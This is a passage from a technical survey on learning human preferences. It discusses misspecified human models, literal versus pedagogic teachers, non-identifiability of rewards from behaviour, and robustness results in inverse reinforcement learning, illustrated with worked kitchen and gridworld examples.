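In simulations on a grid with a cliff, training mostly gave a higher average return when the labeller correctly expected how often the system would move at random. When half of the moves were random, labels from someone who expected this gave an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for labels from someone who expected perfect control. When no moves were random, the labels that assumed perfect control gave 7.9, compared with 3.5 for the others. But when 10% of moves were random, labels that assumed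 perfect control gave a better result than labels that assumed the correct 10%.

The human experiment used simulated driving. Of 259 people recruited online, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed three groups of 46. One group first watched a video of the car driving safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious.

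The groups differed (p = 0.033), and people who had seen the crashes preferred caution more than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. Across all pairs of one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crashes was the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the person who had seen safe driving. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so it may not describe typical labels.

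Dandekar and colleagues didn't measure what a robot would infer from these answers, but an example shows how it could go wrong. Suppose a labeller would value the faster clip 1 point more than the slower one if the car drove well, but she expects it to crash and so values the faster clip 1 point less. A robot that assumes she expects perfect driving will take her choices as evidence that she prefers caution for its own sake. At β = 1, each comparison lowers the log-odds of her true preference by 0.46 on average. More labels would help only if her expectations changed. The researchers suggest showing labellers the system's current behaviour as training proceeds.

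### Differences that people fail to notice

Even an evaluator with full access and accurate expectations may not look closely enough. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are hard because the two answers are nearly equal from comparisons that are hard because an important difference is difficult to spot. In his model the log-odds of a choice are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta_z \Delta$$

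where Δ is the difference in value that she would see after careful thought, β_z is her attention to that particular comparison, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. If Δ is 2 but β_z is 0.1, and there is no default, she picks the better answer 55% of the time. A robot that assumes β = 1 overestimates her attention and so shrinks the gap to 0.2, and more labels only make it surer of 0.2.

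When evaluators' attention varies between comparisons, a robot can also rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Evaluators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C, where the difference is obvious, 88% of the time. The majority is right in every comparison, but a robot that fits one score to each answer under a single β ranks B above A because evaluators prefer B to C so often.

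Xing proves that labels alone can't separate value, attention and defaults. If the defaults are unknown, any set of values fits any data perfectly. Even with no defaults, a robot that lets attention vary can recover the order A, B, C but not the distances between them, so further labels can't raise b(θ*) above θ*'s share among preferences with that order.

Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, provide some evidence of the pattern. If one score per model explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of models (A against B, B against C, C against A) would add up to zero. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, the part of the data that breaks this rule was 4.2%, while chance alone would produce an average of 2.5% (p = 0.008). The excess is small, and Xing notes that pooling different voters and prompts could also produce it. The evidence weakens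 to p = 0.06 when ties count as half a win for each model.

Response times may provide information about the size of a difference that choice labels lack. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But the bars were in plain view, so these data don't show whether people also respond faster when a difference is large but they fail to notice it.

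## A human who teaches and a robot that reads the actions literally

A person who knows that the robot is learning may choose a worse action on purpose, because it shows what she wants. Whether this helps depends on how the robot interprets her. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish two kinds of human. A literal human pursues her reward as though nobody were watching, perhaps with some noise. A pedagogic human also considers what her actions tell the robot. A literal robot assumes that the human is literal, and a pragmatic robot assumes that she is pedagogic. (The word "pragmatic" comes from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener asks why the speaker chose those words.)

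### A pause that means soup

Suppose the cook wants soup, but the robot assigns a probability of 0.25 to soup and 0.75 to salad. Both dishes start with a chopped onion, and the cook can either chop it now or wait one turn. Waiting loses her 2 points if she wants soup, which has to simmer, and 1 point if she wants salad. The robot sees what she does and then fetches tomatoes or spinach. The right ingredient is worth 6 points to her, and β is 1.

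A literal robot expects her to wait 12% of the time if she wants soup and 27% of the time if she wants salad. If she waits, its belief that she wants soup falls to 0.13. If she chops the onion, that belief rises only to 0.29, so the robot fetches spinach either way.

A pragmatic robot reasons that a cook who wanted salad would see that the robot was already inclined to fetch spinach, and would keep chopping. It therefore fetches tomatoes if she waits and spinach if she chops an onion. If the cook knows this and wants soup, waiting is worth −2 + 6 = 4 points to her and chopping is worth 0. If she wants salad, waiting is worth −1 and chopping 6. She then waits 98% of the time when she wants soup and 0.1% of the time when she wants salad, which justifies the robot's interpretation.

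| The cook's action | Literal robot's belief in soup | Pragmatic robot's belief in soup |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0.13 | 0.997 |
| Chops the onion | 0.29 | 0.006 |

The same pause lowers the literal robot's b(θ*), its belief that the cook wants soup, and raises the pragmatic robot's almost to 1. But a literal cook who wants soup chops the onion 88% of the time, and the pragmatic robot treats chopping as near proof that she wants salad. Averaged over the choices she might make, a single action lowers the pragmatic robot's belief in soup from 0.25 to 0.12 and raises the literal robot's to 0.27.

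### When each side reasons about the other

Fisac and colleagues compute such conventions for whole tasks. The human chooses with Boltzmann noise and the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, as before, but Q now also depends on the robot's belief. This makes the calculation circular, because Q depends on what the robot will do next, which depends on its updated belief, which depends on Q. They work backwards from the end of the task, and at each step they look for a fixed point, where the robot interprets her choices correctly and she chooses sensibly given that interpretation.

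There can be more than one fixed point. In the onion example, the robot could also fetch spinach after a pause and tomatoes after an onion, and the cook's best choices would support that convention too. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a red button and a blue button used to request a red object and a blue object. The reverse pairing works equally well if both sides expect it. Fisac and colleagues suggest people tend to settle on whichever convention stands out.

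In the cooking task, soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Either partner can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. In a demonstration, the human wants soup and the robot initially expects salad. She acts the same way whether the robot is literal or pragmatic. On the second turn she waits, when a cook who wanted salad would have added spinach. Only the pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup and finishes it with her.

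With four recipes and an even prior, the pairs made the right dish this often:

| Human's rationality | Literal human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 23.5% | 29.2% |
| β = 2.5 | 37.8% | 70.3% |
| β = 5 | 45.6% | 97.3% |
| Never errs | 70.8% | 100% |

A literal pair fails 29% of the time even when the human never makes a mistake, so her errors are not the only cause of failure. A pedagogic human with β = 5 fails much less often, even though she makes some mistakes.

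*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports a similar gain when the teacher and learner are both artificial agents. In one of its tasks, observers identified a naive teacher's goal 82% of the time and a pedagogic teacher's goal every time. But the main comparisons in both papers change the teacher and the learner together, so they show what a matched pair can achieve, not what happens when the robot is wrong about the human.

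### Which mismatch costs more

Milli and Dragan studied the mismatched pairs. In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that grass is allowed, then sees the human take the pavement. A literal robot lowers that belief to 1/3, and a pragmatic robot lowers it to 0. If the human is literal and has no objection to grass, the pragmatic robot has ruled out her true preference. The opposite mismatch is milder. If a pedagogic human wants the robot to keep off the grass, a literal robot that sees her take the pavement gives her true preference a probability of only 2/3, while a pragmatic robot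 would be certain of it. Three more walks on the pavement raise the literal robot's probability to 0.94.

They also prove a ranking that holds for any game in which both sides receive the same payoff, whether the payoff is reward or the accuracy of the robot's guess. Writing U for the average payoff, they show that

$$U(\text{pedagogic},\text{pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{pedagogic},\text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal},\text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal},\text{pragmatic})$$

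where the human comes first in each pair. The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human. The second holds because a pedagogic human, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. Wrongly assuming that a person teaches is therefore never better, on average, than wrongly assuming that she doesn't.

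The second inequality requires the human to teach in a way suited to a literal robot. The cook who paused was teaching as if her robot were pragmatic, so the ranking doesn't cover her. If the robot is literal, she loses 2 points and lowers its belief that she prefers soup, so she does worse than a cook who never thought about the robot.

### Eight rewards and real people

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on human data from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people recruited online moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight candidate rewards. The participants knew which colours were safe. Some played only for their own points. The others also earned the points that a partner, after watching them, won on a different grid.

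People showing the task visited more kinds of safe tile than people only doing it, and they returned more often to tiles they had already visited (an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10). The two groups won about the same number of points, so the detours had almost no downside, unlike the pause in the kitchen. Ho and colleagues found that a standard algorithm with no model of teaching recovered the rewards more accurately from showing than from doing.

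Milli and Dragan gave both sets of demonstrations to a literal and a pragmatic robot, each with an even prior of 1/8 per reward. The pragmatic robot assumed that a teacher maximises

$$r + \kappa\,\big[b'_{\text{literal}}(\theta^*) - b_{\text{literal}}(\theta^*)\big]$$

where r is the reward for a step, the bracket is the rise in a literal robot's belief in her true preference, and κ is how much she cares about teaching. The score was how often the robot's most probable reward was the right one, which is not the same as b(θ*).

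| Human | Robot | Rank in the theory | Rank with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 1 | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 2 | 1 |
| Literal | Literal | 3 | 3 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 4 | 4 |

The theory correctly predicted which mismatch would do more harm. Surprisingly, though, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic robot even with people who were trying to teach (top of the table). The difference was not statistically significant, but the pragmatic robot should have had a clear advantage, as it did with simulated teachers.

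One explanation is that people asked to teach don't always do so. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They acknowledge that this explains only part of the result, since at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

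A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted human teachers' moves far better than either model alone, but a robot that used it inferred the reward no better. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can predict actions better and still be worse for inferring preferences, and they give a small example with two preferences and nine observations. The better predictor in their example matches the observed frequencies exactly. It is worse for inferring preferences only because the robot starts with an even prior, while one preference occurs twice as often as the other. With the right prior, it is the better model for inference too. Their general point still holds when all the models are somewhat wrong, as in Steinhardt and Evans's case of the person who does a boring task for 99 days.

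Milli and Dragan conclude that assuming that people are teaching is brittle, and that a literal robot may be the safer choice. They suggest making robots easier to teach instead of making robots that read more into what people do.

### A guarantee after one action

Lazarski and Fisac defend the pragmatic robot with an example in which a literal robot can't be corrected. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked one block on another. Shape A needs two more blocks beside the stack. Shape B needs one beside it and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot does.

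A literal human places her block at the side if she wants A, and does so half the time if she wants B. A side placement therefore raises a literal robot's belief in A from b to 2b/(1 + b), however rational it assumes her to be. If b is below 1/3, the new belief is below 1/2 and the robot completes B. Placing the block on top instead rules out A, so in this case a human who wants A cannot get it with either placement.

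The Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response algorithm works out how a noisy version of the literal robot would respond to each of the human's actions. For each goal, it then finds the best action for a human who anticipates those responses. In this example, the best action is a side placement if the goal is A and a top placement if the goal is B. The pragmatic robot then treats a side placement as a request for A.

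The guarantee requires that no action be best for two different goals, and that the pair can still earn as much reward with teaching as if the robot had known the goal all along. If both conditions hold and both partners are perfectly rational, the robot's belief in the true goal reaches 1 after one human action, and the pair's strategy is optimal for the rest of the task. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side.

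The conditions exclude many ordinary tasks. The onion example doesn't meet them because pausing loses 2 points. The first condition also requires at least as many actions as goals, so a single choice among five ingredients can't identify one of eight recipes.

Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only in calculations for the two-shape task, without human participants. They plotted the robot's belief after one action for different priors and levels of rationality. As β rose, the literal robot's belief levelled off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's approached 1. By their formulas, if the belief in A starts at 0.25 and the modelled robot's β is 1, a side placement raises the pragmatic robot's belief to 0.40 when the human's β is 1 and to 0.86 when the human's β is 5.

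They answer Milli and Dragan by arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more to human cues even if its model is inaccurate, which gives the person more control. That is true when the person knows the convention, but the pragmatic robot can do worse than the literal one when she doesn't. Suppose again that the prior on A is 0.25 and that she is literal and never errs. The literal robot completes B every time, so the pair succeeds in 75% of games. The pragmatic robot always gets A right, but it mistakes half of the people who want B for people who want A, so the pair succeeds in 62.5%. When it makes that mistake, b(θ*) is zero.

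### When she misjudges what the robot believes

A robot that knows a person is teaching also needs to know what she thinks it already believes, because that affects what she chooses to show. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) analyses a teacher who gives a learner one example at a time. Before each example, both work out how she should choose it given the learner's current belief. If she knows the learner's prior, the learner's belief in the truth converges to 1, and in simulations it usually does so faster than without teaching.

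If the teacher is wrong about the learner's prior, the learner's belief in the truth, averaged over runs, can level off below 1. She can't observe the learner's belief, so she calculates it from the wrong prior. As she becomes convinced that the learner knows the answer, she picks examples almost uniformly at random. The learner still treats each one as a deliberate hint, and its belief drifts until it is certain of something. If its belief in the truth averages 0.9 when her choices become almost random, about 90% of runs end in certainty about the truth and 10% in certainty about something false. The average therefore stays at 0.9, although hardly any single run does.

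Wang and colleagues conjecture from simulations with three and four candidates that the final average is at least 1 − ε/p. Here ε is the distance between the prior the teacher imagines and the learner's real prior, and p is the probability of the truth under her imagined prior. With p = 0.25 and ε = 0.05, the average would be at least 0.8. A literal learner with a literal teacher has no such limit, since its belief in the truth converges to 1 from any prior that doesn't exclude the truth. In this setting, then, teaching speeds up learning if the teacher is right about the learner, but can keep the learner short of certainty if she is wrong.

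In Li and colleagues' version of ChefWorld, a particle filter kept updating the simulated cook's estimate of the robot's belief, but the robot could still misread her actions until her estimate matched its belief.

Real teachers misjudge learners too. In experiments reported in *When teaching breaks down*, adults were confident that they had taught well, but newcomers to the task failed to learn from them. The teachers' examples were good but didn't address wrong ideas that a newcomer would find plausible. People do better when they get feedback. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (2024) reports two experiments, with 312 adults in total, in which teachers took learners' background knowledge into account and changed their examples in response to feedback.

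A robot can supply that feedback. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) asked people to teach a program a rule for sorting cards by placing one card at a time. The program estimated what each teacher thought it had learned. When this differed from what it had learned, it gave her a message with the rule she seemed to be teaching and the alternative it hadn't yet ruled out. In data from 30 people, teachers placed more informative cards after these messages than after ordinary statements of uncertainty from either of two comparison programs (p < 0.003 for each). The teachers found the feedback more useful but were no more confident that the program had understood them, and the sessions took about as long. Callaghan and colleagues modelled only two human biases in a simple task, so the result doesn't show how well a robot could track a teacher's beliefs in a kitchen.

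## Preferences and errors that behaviour cannot separate

Suppose the cook in the two-dish kitchen might want her soup plain, with basil or with parsley, but there are no herbs in the house. Her probability of choosing tomatoes over spinach is the same whichever of the three soups she wants. The robot can become certain that she wants soup, but it can never learn which one from her choices between tomatoes and spinach.

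Call a candidate an imitator of θ* if the robot's model expects it to produce exactly the same behaviour as θ* in every situation the robot observes. Let I be the set of all the imitators, including θ* itself. Whatever the cook does, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each imitator by the same likelihood, so the ratios between these beliefs stay at their prior values for ever. If b₀ is the prior, then

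$$b(\theta^*) = \frac{b_0(\theta^*)}{\sum_{\theta \in I} b_0(\theta)}\; b(I) \;\le\; \frac{b_0(\theta^*)}{\sum_{\theta \in I} b_0(\theta)}$$

where b(I) is the robot's total belief in the imitators. If the three soups and the salad each start at 0.25, the belief in the right soup can rise from 0.25 to 1/3 and no further. At β = 1, a lead of five tomatoes already takes it to 0.333.

This plateau appears in every run, and the cook's mistakes don't cause it. The robot's belief reaches the same limit when the cook never errs, and frequent errors only delay it. The limit depends on the robot's model. For example, a cook who likes basil may open the empty herb drawer and sigh, but a robot whose model covers only tomatoes and spinach learns nothing from that.

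The prior also continues to affect the robot's belief, however much behaviour it observes. If the robot starts with 0.6 on plain soup, 0.1 on basil, 0.05 on parsley and 0.25 on salad, its belief in a basil lover's true preference can't exceed 0.13. The belief in a preference can approach 1 from any prior above zero only if the preference is identifiable, meaning that no other preference leads to the same behaviour.

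### A planner for every reward

The three soup cooks plan in the same way and differ only in what they want. The problem gets worse if the robot doesn't know how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and limitations. The robot sees only the behaviour π, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with it if p(R) = π.

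Every reward is compatible with every behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless. Less trivially, define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

so a cook who wants soup and pursues it sensibly acts exactly like a cook who hates soup and always does what serves her worst. If the robot gives the sensible cook a prior of 0.9 and her mirror image 0.1, and considers nobody else, its belief in the sensible cook stays at 0.9 however many dinners it watches.

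Buying herbs would distinguish the three soup cooks, but no new situation would distinguish these two, because the mirror image reverses both the goal and how the person pursues it in every situation, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the robot knows exactly what the person would do in every state, and it still cannot tell the two apart.

### Why simplicity doesn't choose the right pair

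Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. They compare a reasonable account of a person with several degenerate ones. In the kitchen, the accounts would explain an accidental bunch of spinach like this:

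| Planner | Reward | Why she picked the spinach |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, with human weaknesses | Soup | She slipped |
| The negative of that planner | The negative of soup | She failed for once to do the worst thing |
| Ignores the reward | Zero everywhere | She always does that in this state |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wanted spinach at that moment |
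| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | It was what she wanted least |

A program for any compatible pair can also produce the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pairs in the last three rows need only a description of the behaviour and a few lines of code, so they are close to this minimum. The mirror image needs only two more minus signs than the sensible pair.

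Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is far from the minimum. It must specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers sway what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and within one person over time, so a program would need extra information to pick one. This part of the argument is a conjecture backed by qualitative evidence. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since some contrived language could give the right pair the shortest code.

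A common simplicity prior halves a candidate's probability for each extra bit of program. In a rough calculation, if the two minus signs take 3 bits, the prior favours the sensible cook over her mirror image by 8 to 1, and the robot's belief in her stays at 0.89 if it considers only these two candidates. But if the sensible pair takes 20 bits more than a degenerate one, the odds against it start at about a million to one, and the cook's behaviour can never improve them. So simplicity helps somewhat against the mirror image, but it makes the robot's belief much less accurate when the robot also considers the degenerate pairs.

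### How much the robot could lose

Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the robot can't avoid a large potential regret, the reward it loses by not knowing what the person wants. They rely on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals. The idea fits in one line. Write V for the total reward under R of whatever the robot does, and V_max and V_min for the best and worst totals it could achieve. Its regret if the person wants R, plus its regret if she wants −R, is

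$$(V_{\max} - V) + (V - V_{\min}) = V_{\max} - V_{\min}$$

At least one of the two regrets is therefore at least half the largest regret possible.

Suppose the best the robot can do is worth 10 points to the sensible cook and the worst is worth −10. If it always helps with the soup, its regret is 0 for her and 20 for her mirror image. If it tosses a coin to choose between helping and sabotage, its expected regret is 10 for either. The theorem concerns this worst case, regardless of its probability. A robot that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the sensible cook and helps has an expected regret of only 2.

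### How little the robot has to assume

The usual reply is that a few modest assumptions about human error are enough to separate preferences from errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope so too. They call these assumptions normative because they define what counts as approximately rational and which rewards are likely, which observation alone can't establish. People seem to share some of these assumptions already, since they constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes and often agree.

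The robots in the earlier sections used such assumptions. In a single choice, reversing the signs of β and every reward leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged, so assuming that β is positive rules out the explanation with both signs reversed. The short list of dishes rules out rewards such as "1 for whatever she does". In the two-dish kitchen, these two assumptions let the robot's belief in soup tend to 1.

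But even a modest assumption can be false. The short-sighted cook doesn't usually do what is best for her, and the robot can't learn this from her dinner choices.

How a person reaches her decisions is also evidence of her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a very strong hand. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. Each motive leads to the same call through a different algorithm, so someone who could read Alice's algorithm could tell which motive she had. That requires knowing what the algorithm's variables stand for, which is hard to work out in a human brain.

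### Which wrong models are harmless

No assumption about people is exactly true, so a designer needs to know which false assumptions do harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for a robot with unlimited data. The human's real way of choosing, g, turns her reward R* into behaviour. The robot assumes f instead, and settles on some reward R_h with f(R_h) = g(R*). They call the error harmless if R_h and R* are equivalent, which can mean that the two rewards have the same best behaviour or, more strictly, that they rank all possible behaviours in the same order.

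Their central lemma applies when the model would recover an equivalent reward from a human it described correctly. The lemma states that a wrong model is then harmless exactly when the real human acts as the model would expect of someone with an equivalent reward. To use it, one needs to know which changes to a reward preserve equivalence. Three kinds preserve the whole ranking:

- multiplying the reward by a positive number
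- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average
- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for any function Φ

Shaping adds Φ to the person's reward when they enter a state and subtracts it when they leave. The subtracted amount is larger by just enough to offset discounting, so the two cancel.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, report that the optimal-human model is highly sensitive to errors, the Boltzmann model tolerates at least moderate ones, and the maximum-causal-entropy model lies somewhere between. This last model assumes that the human maximises her reward plus α times the randomness of her present and future choices, so she is drawn to actions that keep many options open.

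| Robot's model | Errors that preserve the best behaviour | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if her best action in each state is also her most frequent | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong α |

The entries for the first two models follow from the lemma and the list of changes. An optimal human's behaviour depends only on which actions are best, so every equivalent reward predicts the same behaviour, and the lemma doesn't allow the human to behave differently from the model. Even when the model is right, her behaviour doesn't reveal how she ranks the worse options. A Boltzmann robot assumes her most frequent action is her best, so it finds the best behaviour if her most frequent action is in fact best in every state. To get the whole ranking right, it also needs the exact ratios between her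 choices, up to a change of scale. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment from 2024, gives the result for a wrong α and notes that α may vary with the person's reward.

These conclusions assume that the robot can consider any reward function, including rescaled ones. They also concern only which actions are best under the learned reward. The robot's belief in the person's true preferences, b(θ*), can still go to zero when β is wrong.

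All three models require the correct discount factor and a correct idea of how the world responds to actions. Suppose the cook who chooses between a two-turn salad worth 2 and a five-turn soup worth 5 now discounts by a factor of 0.5 per turn, instead of planning only three turns ahead. Salad is then worth 0.5 to her at the start and soup 0.16, so she usually makes salad. A robot that assumes a factor of 0.9 would conclude that salad is worth at least 73% as much as soup, when the true figure is 40%. If it could serve her either two ready-made salads or one ready-made soup, it would serve the salads, although she would prefer the soup.

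### How far off a slightly wrong model can be

Equivalence is a crude standard because it treats a reward that narrowly fails it the same as a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measure the size of the error. They reject the squared distance that Hong and colleagues used, because doubling a reward can move it a long way by that measure without changing any decision. A reward of 0.01 for soup and −0.01 for salad, meanwhile, is very close to its opposite, which favours salad.

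The STARC distance first removes whatever shaping and redistribution can add to each reward, then rescales each reward to length 1 and takes half the ordinary distance between the results. It runs from 0, when two rewards rank all behaviour identically, to 1, when one is the negative of the other. A model is ε-robust to a given kind of human if the learned reward always lies within ε of the true one.

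They conclude that, by this measure, very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the reward. This doesn't necessarily contradict the linear bound of Hong and colleagues. Skalse and Abate point out that the bound assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have, and relies on strong log-concavity, which nobody has shown to be plausible.

A short calculation with the discount factor shows how a mild error can become a large one. A robot that assumes a factor γ̂ can't detect shaping terms of the form γ̂Φ(s′) − Φ(s), because they lower the value of every action in a state by the same amount. The reward it learns may therefore contain such a term of any size. Under the true factor γ, the term splits into two parts:

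$$\hat\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (\hat\gamma - \gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The bracketed term is harmless, but the remainder is a real reward for reaching s′. If γ is 0.9, γ̂ is 0.901 and Φ is 10,000 whenever there is spinach on the counter, the remainder adds 10 points for each turn the spinach is there, as much as a finished dish earns. The remainder causes harm once someone uses the learned reward with the correct discount factor.

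This worst case requires enormous rewards. If no reward could exceed 10 points in size, Φ in this example could reach only about 20, and the spurious bonus only about 0.02 points. Limits on the candidate rewards therefore matter as much here as they did against the degenerate pairs.

### New tasks that break ties

When the ambiguity arises because the robot has seen the person in too few situations, it can observe them in other tasks. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a person who brings the same unknown reward θ* to many tasks, each of which adds a known reward. For example, a driver may care equally about courtesy when parking and when overtaking. They prove that two rewards lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant, which never affects a decision.

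If the robot can choose the tasks, it can find θ* by bisection. Suppose basil changes the cook's enjoyment of soup by somewhere between −1 and 1 point. The robot offers her basil soup or plain soup. If she takes the basil, its value is at least 0, so the robot next offers it with a penalty of half a point, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so seven answers locate the value to within 0.01. The algorithm does this for every state at once, since each demonstration shows what she would do in all of them, so the number of tasks needed for an accuracy of ε grows only like log(1/ε).

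The robot could also use the tasks' known rewards to identify the mirror-image cook, who would turn down basil soup when the robot offered her a generous payment to take it. This works only because the robot assumes that she wants the payment, and that assumption is itself normative.

The proof also requires a human who never errs. By the seventh offer, the options differ by less than 0.02 points, and a cook with β = 1 picks the better one barely more than half the time. One wrong answer permanently confines the search to the wrong half of the range, much as one mistake rules out θ* for a robot that assumes the human never errs. A robot that allowed for noise would have to repeat the later offers many thousands of times.

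When the robot can't choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues limit its mistakes instead. It keeps a region of possible rewards and acts on the one at the centre. If its plan loses the person more than ε, she shows it what she would have done, and the robot cuts away about half the region. With d unknown numbers in the reward, it makes at most

$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

mistakes, however awkward the sequence of tasks. For five numbers and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 270. The robot may never identify θ*, because it learns only from tasks it gets wrong.

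### Choosing where to watch

Villin and colleagues let the robot choose the environment the person acts in, such as the layout of a maze. They assume the person follows the maximum-causal-entropy model with a known amount of noise. Her behaviour in any one maze reveals her reward only in certain directions, which they call the maze's identifiable subspace. It can't reveal shaping terms, for instance, or the value of squares she can't reach. Her behaviour in a different maze reveals different directions.

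The algorithm first cycles through the available mazes to get a rough estimate. It then repeatedly picks the maze expected to add most to what it knows. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the guarantee limits the loss in a new maze P to the order of

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m} \;+\; g_\perp(P)\,B^2$$

leaving out logarithms. Here d_U is the number of directions that the available mazes reveal between them, d_⋆ also reflects how variable the demonstrations are, and B limits the size of the reward. The first term shrinks with more data and doesn't grow with the number of mazes on offer. The second depends on g_⊥(P), which measures how much good behaviour in P relies on directions that none of the available mazes reveals. It is zero for the mazes on offer. For others it may not be, and more demonstrations in the same mazes can't reduce it, just as more tomatoes can't reveal a taste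 for basil.

In a test with 100 random mazes and three possible goals, active selection without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes, where every goal is walled off. The person then wanders at random, which shows that all the squares she can reach are worth the same to her. Active selection brought no benefit when the available surroundings all revealed the same directions. The theorem covers the two-phase version, which did worse than the version without a first phase until about 60 demonstrations.

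Besides a wrong noise level, the appendix on imperfect demonstrators covers anyone who acts, in every available maze, as the model expects of a person with some nearby reward θ̃. The robot then learns θ̃, and the guarantee gains a constant term proportional to what the person loses by acting on θ̃ instead of θ*. This covers someone who has slightly misunderstood the goal. It probably doesn't cover someone who plans only three steps ahead, since her behaviour would fit one reward in a maze with a nearby goal and another where all the goals are far away. New mazes can thus separate θ* from other rewards that fit the behaviour in some mazes, but they can't correct an error that looks like the same wrong preference in every maze.

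### When a low belief costs nothing

A robot may not need to break the tie. Write Q_R(a; θ) for the value of the robot's own action a to a person who wants θ. By the robot's belief, the expected loss from taking a is

$$L(a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\Big[\max_{a'} Q_R(a';\theta) - Q_R(a;\theta)\Big]$$

This is zero exactly when a is best for every candidate that still has some probability. In the kitchen without herbs, a robot that is sure the cook wants soup should fetch tomatoes whether she would like basil, parsley or neither. Its belief in her true preference stays at 1/3, but she loses nothing. Amin and colleagues make the same point about a task that never changes. After one demonstration, the robot can copy the person perfectly for ever without knowing why she acts as she does.

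The same belief becomes a problem if the robot goes shopping. In this example, the herb she likes would add 1 point to the soup, and any other herb would take 1 away. If the robot gives each of the three soups a probability of 1/3, buying basil would lower the score by 1/3 of a point on average, so it buys no herbs. If it had known her preference, it would have gained her 2/3 of a point on average.
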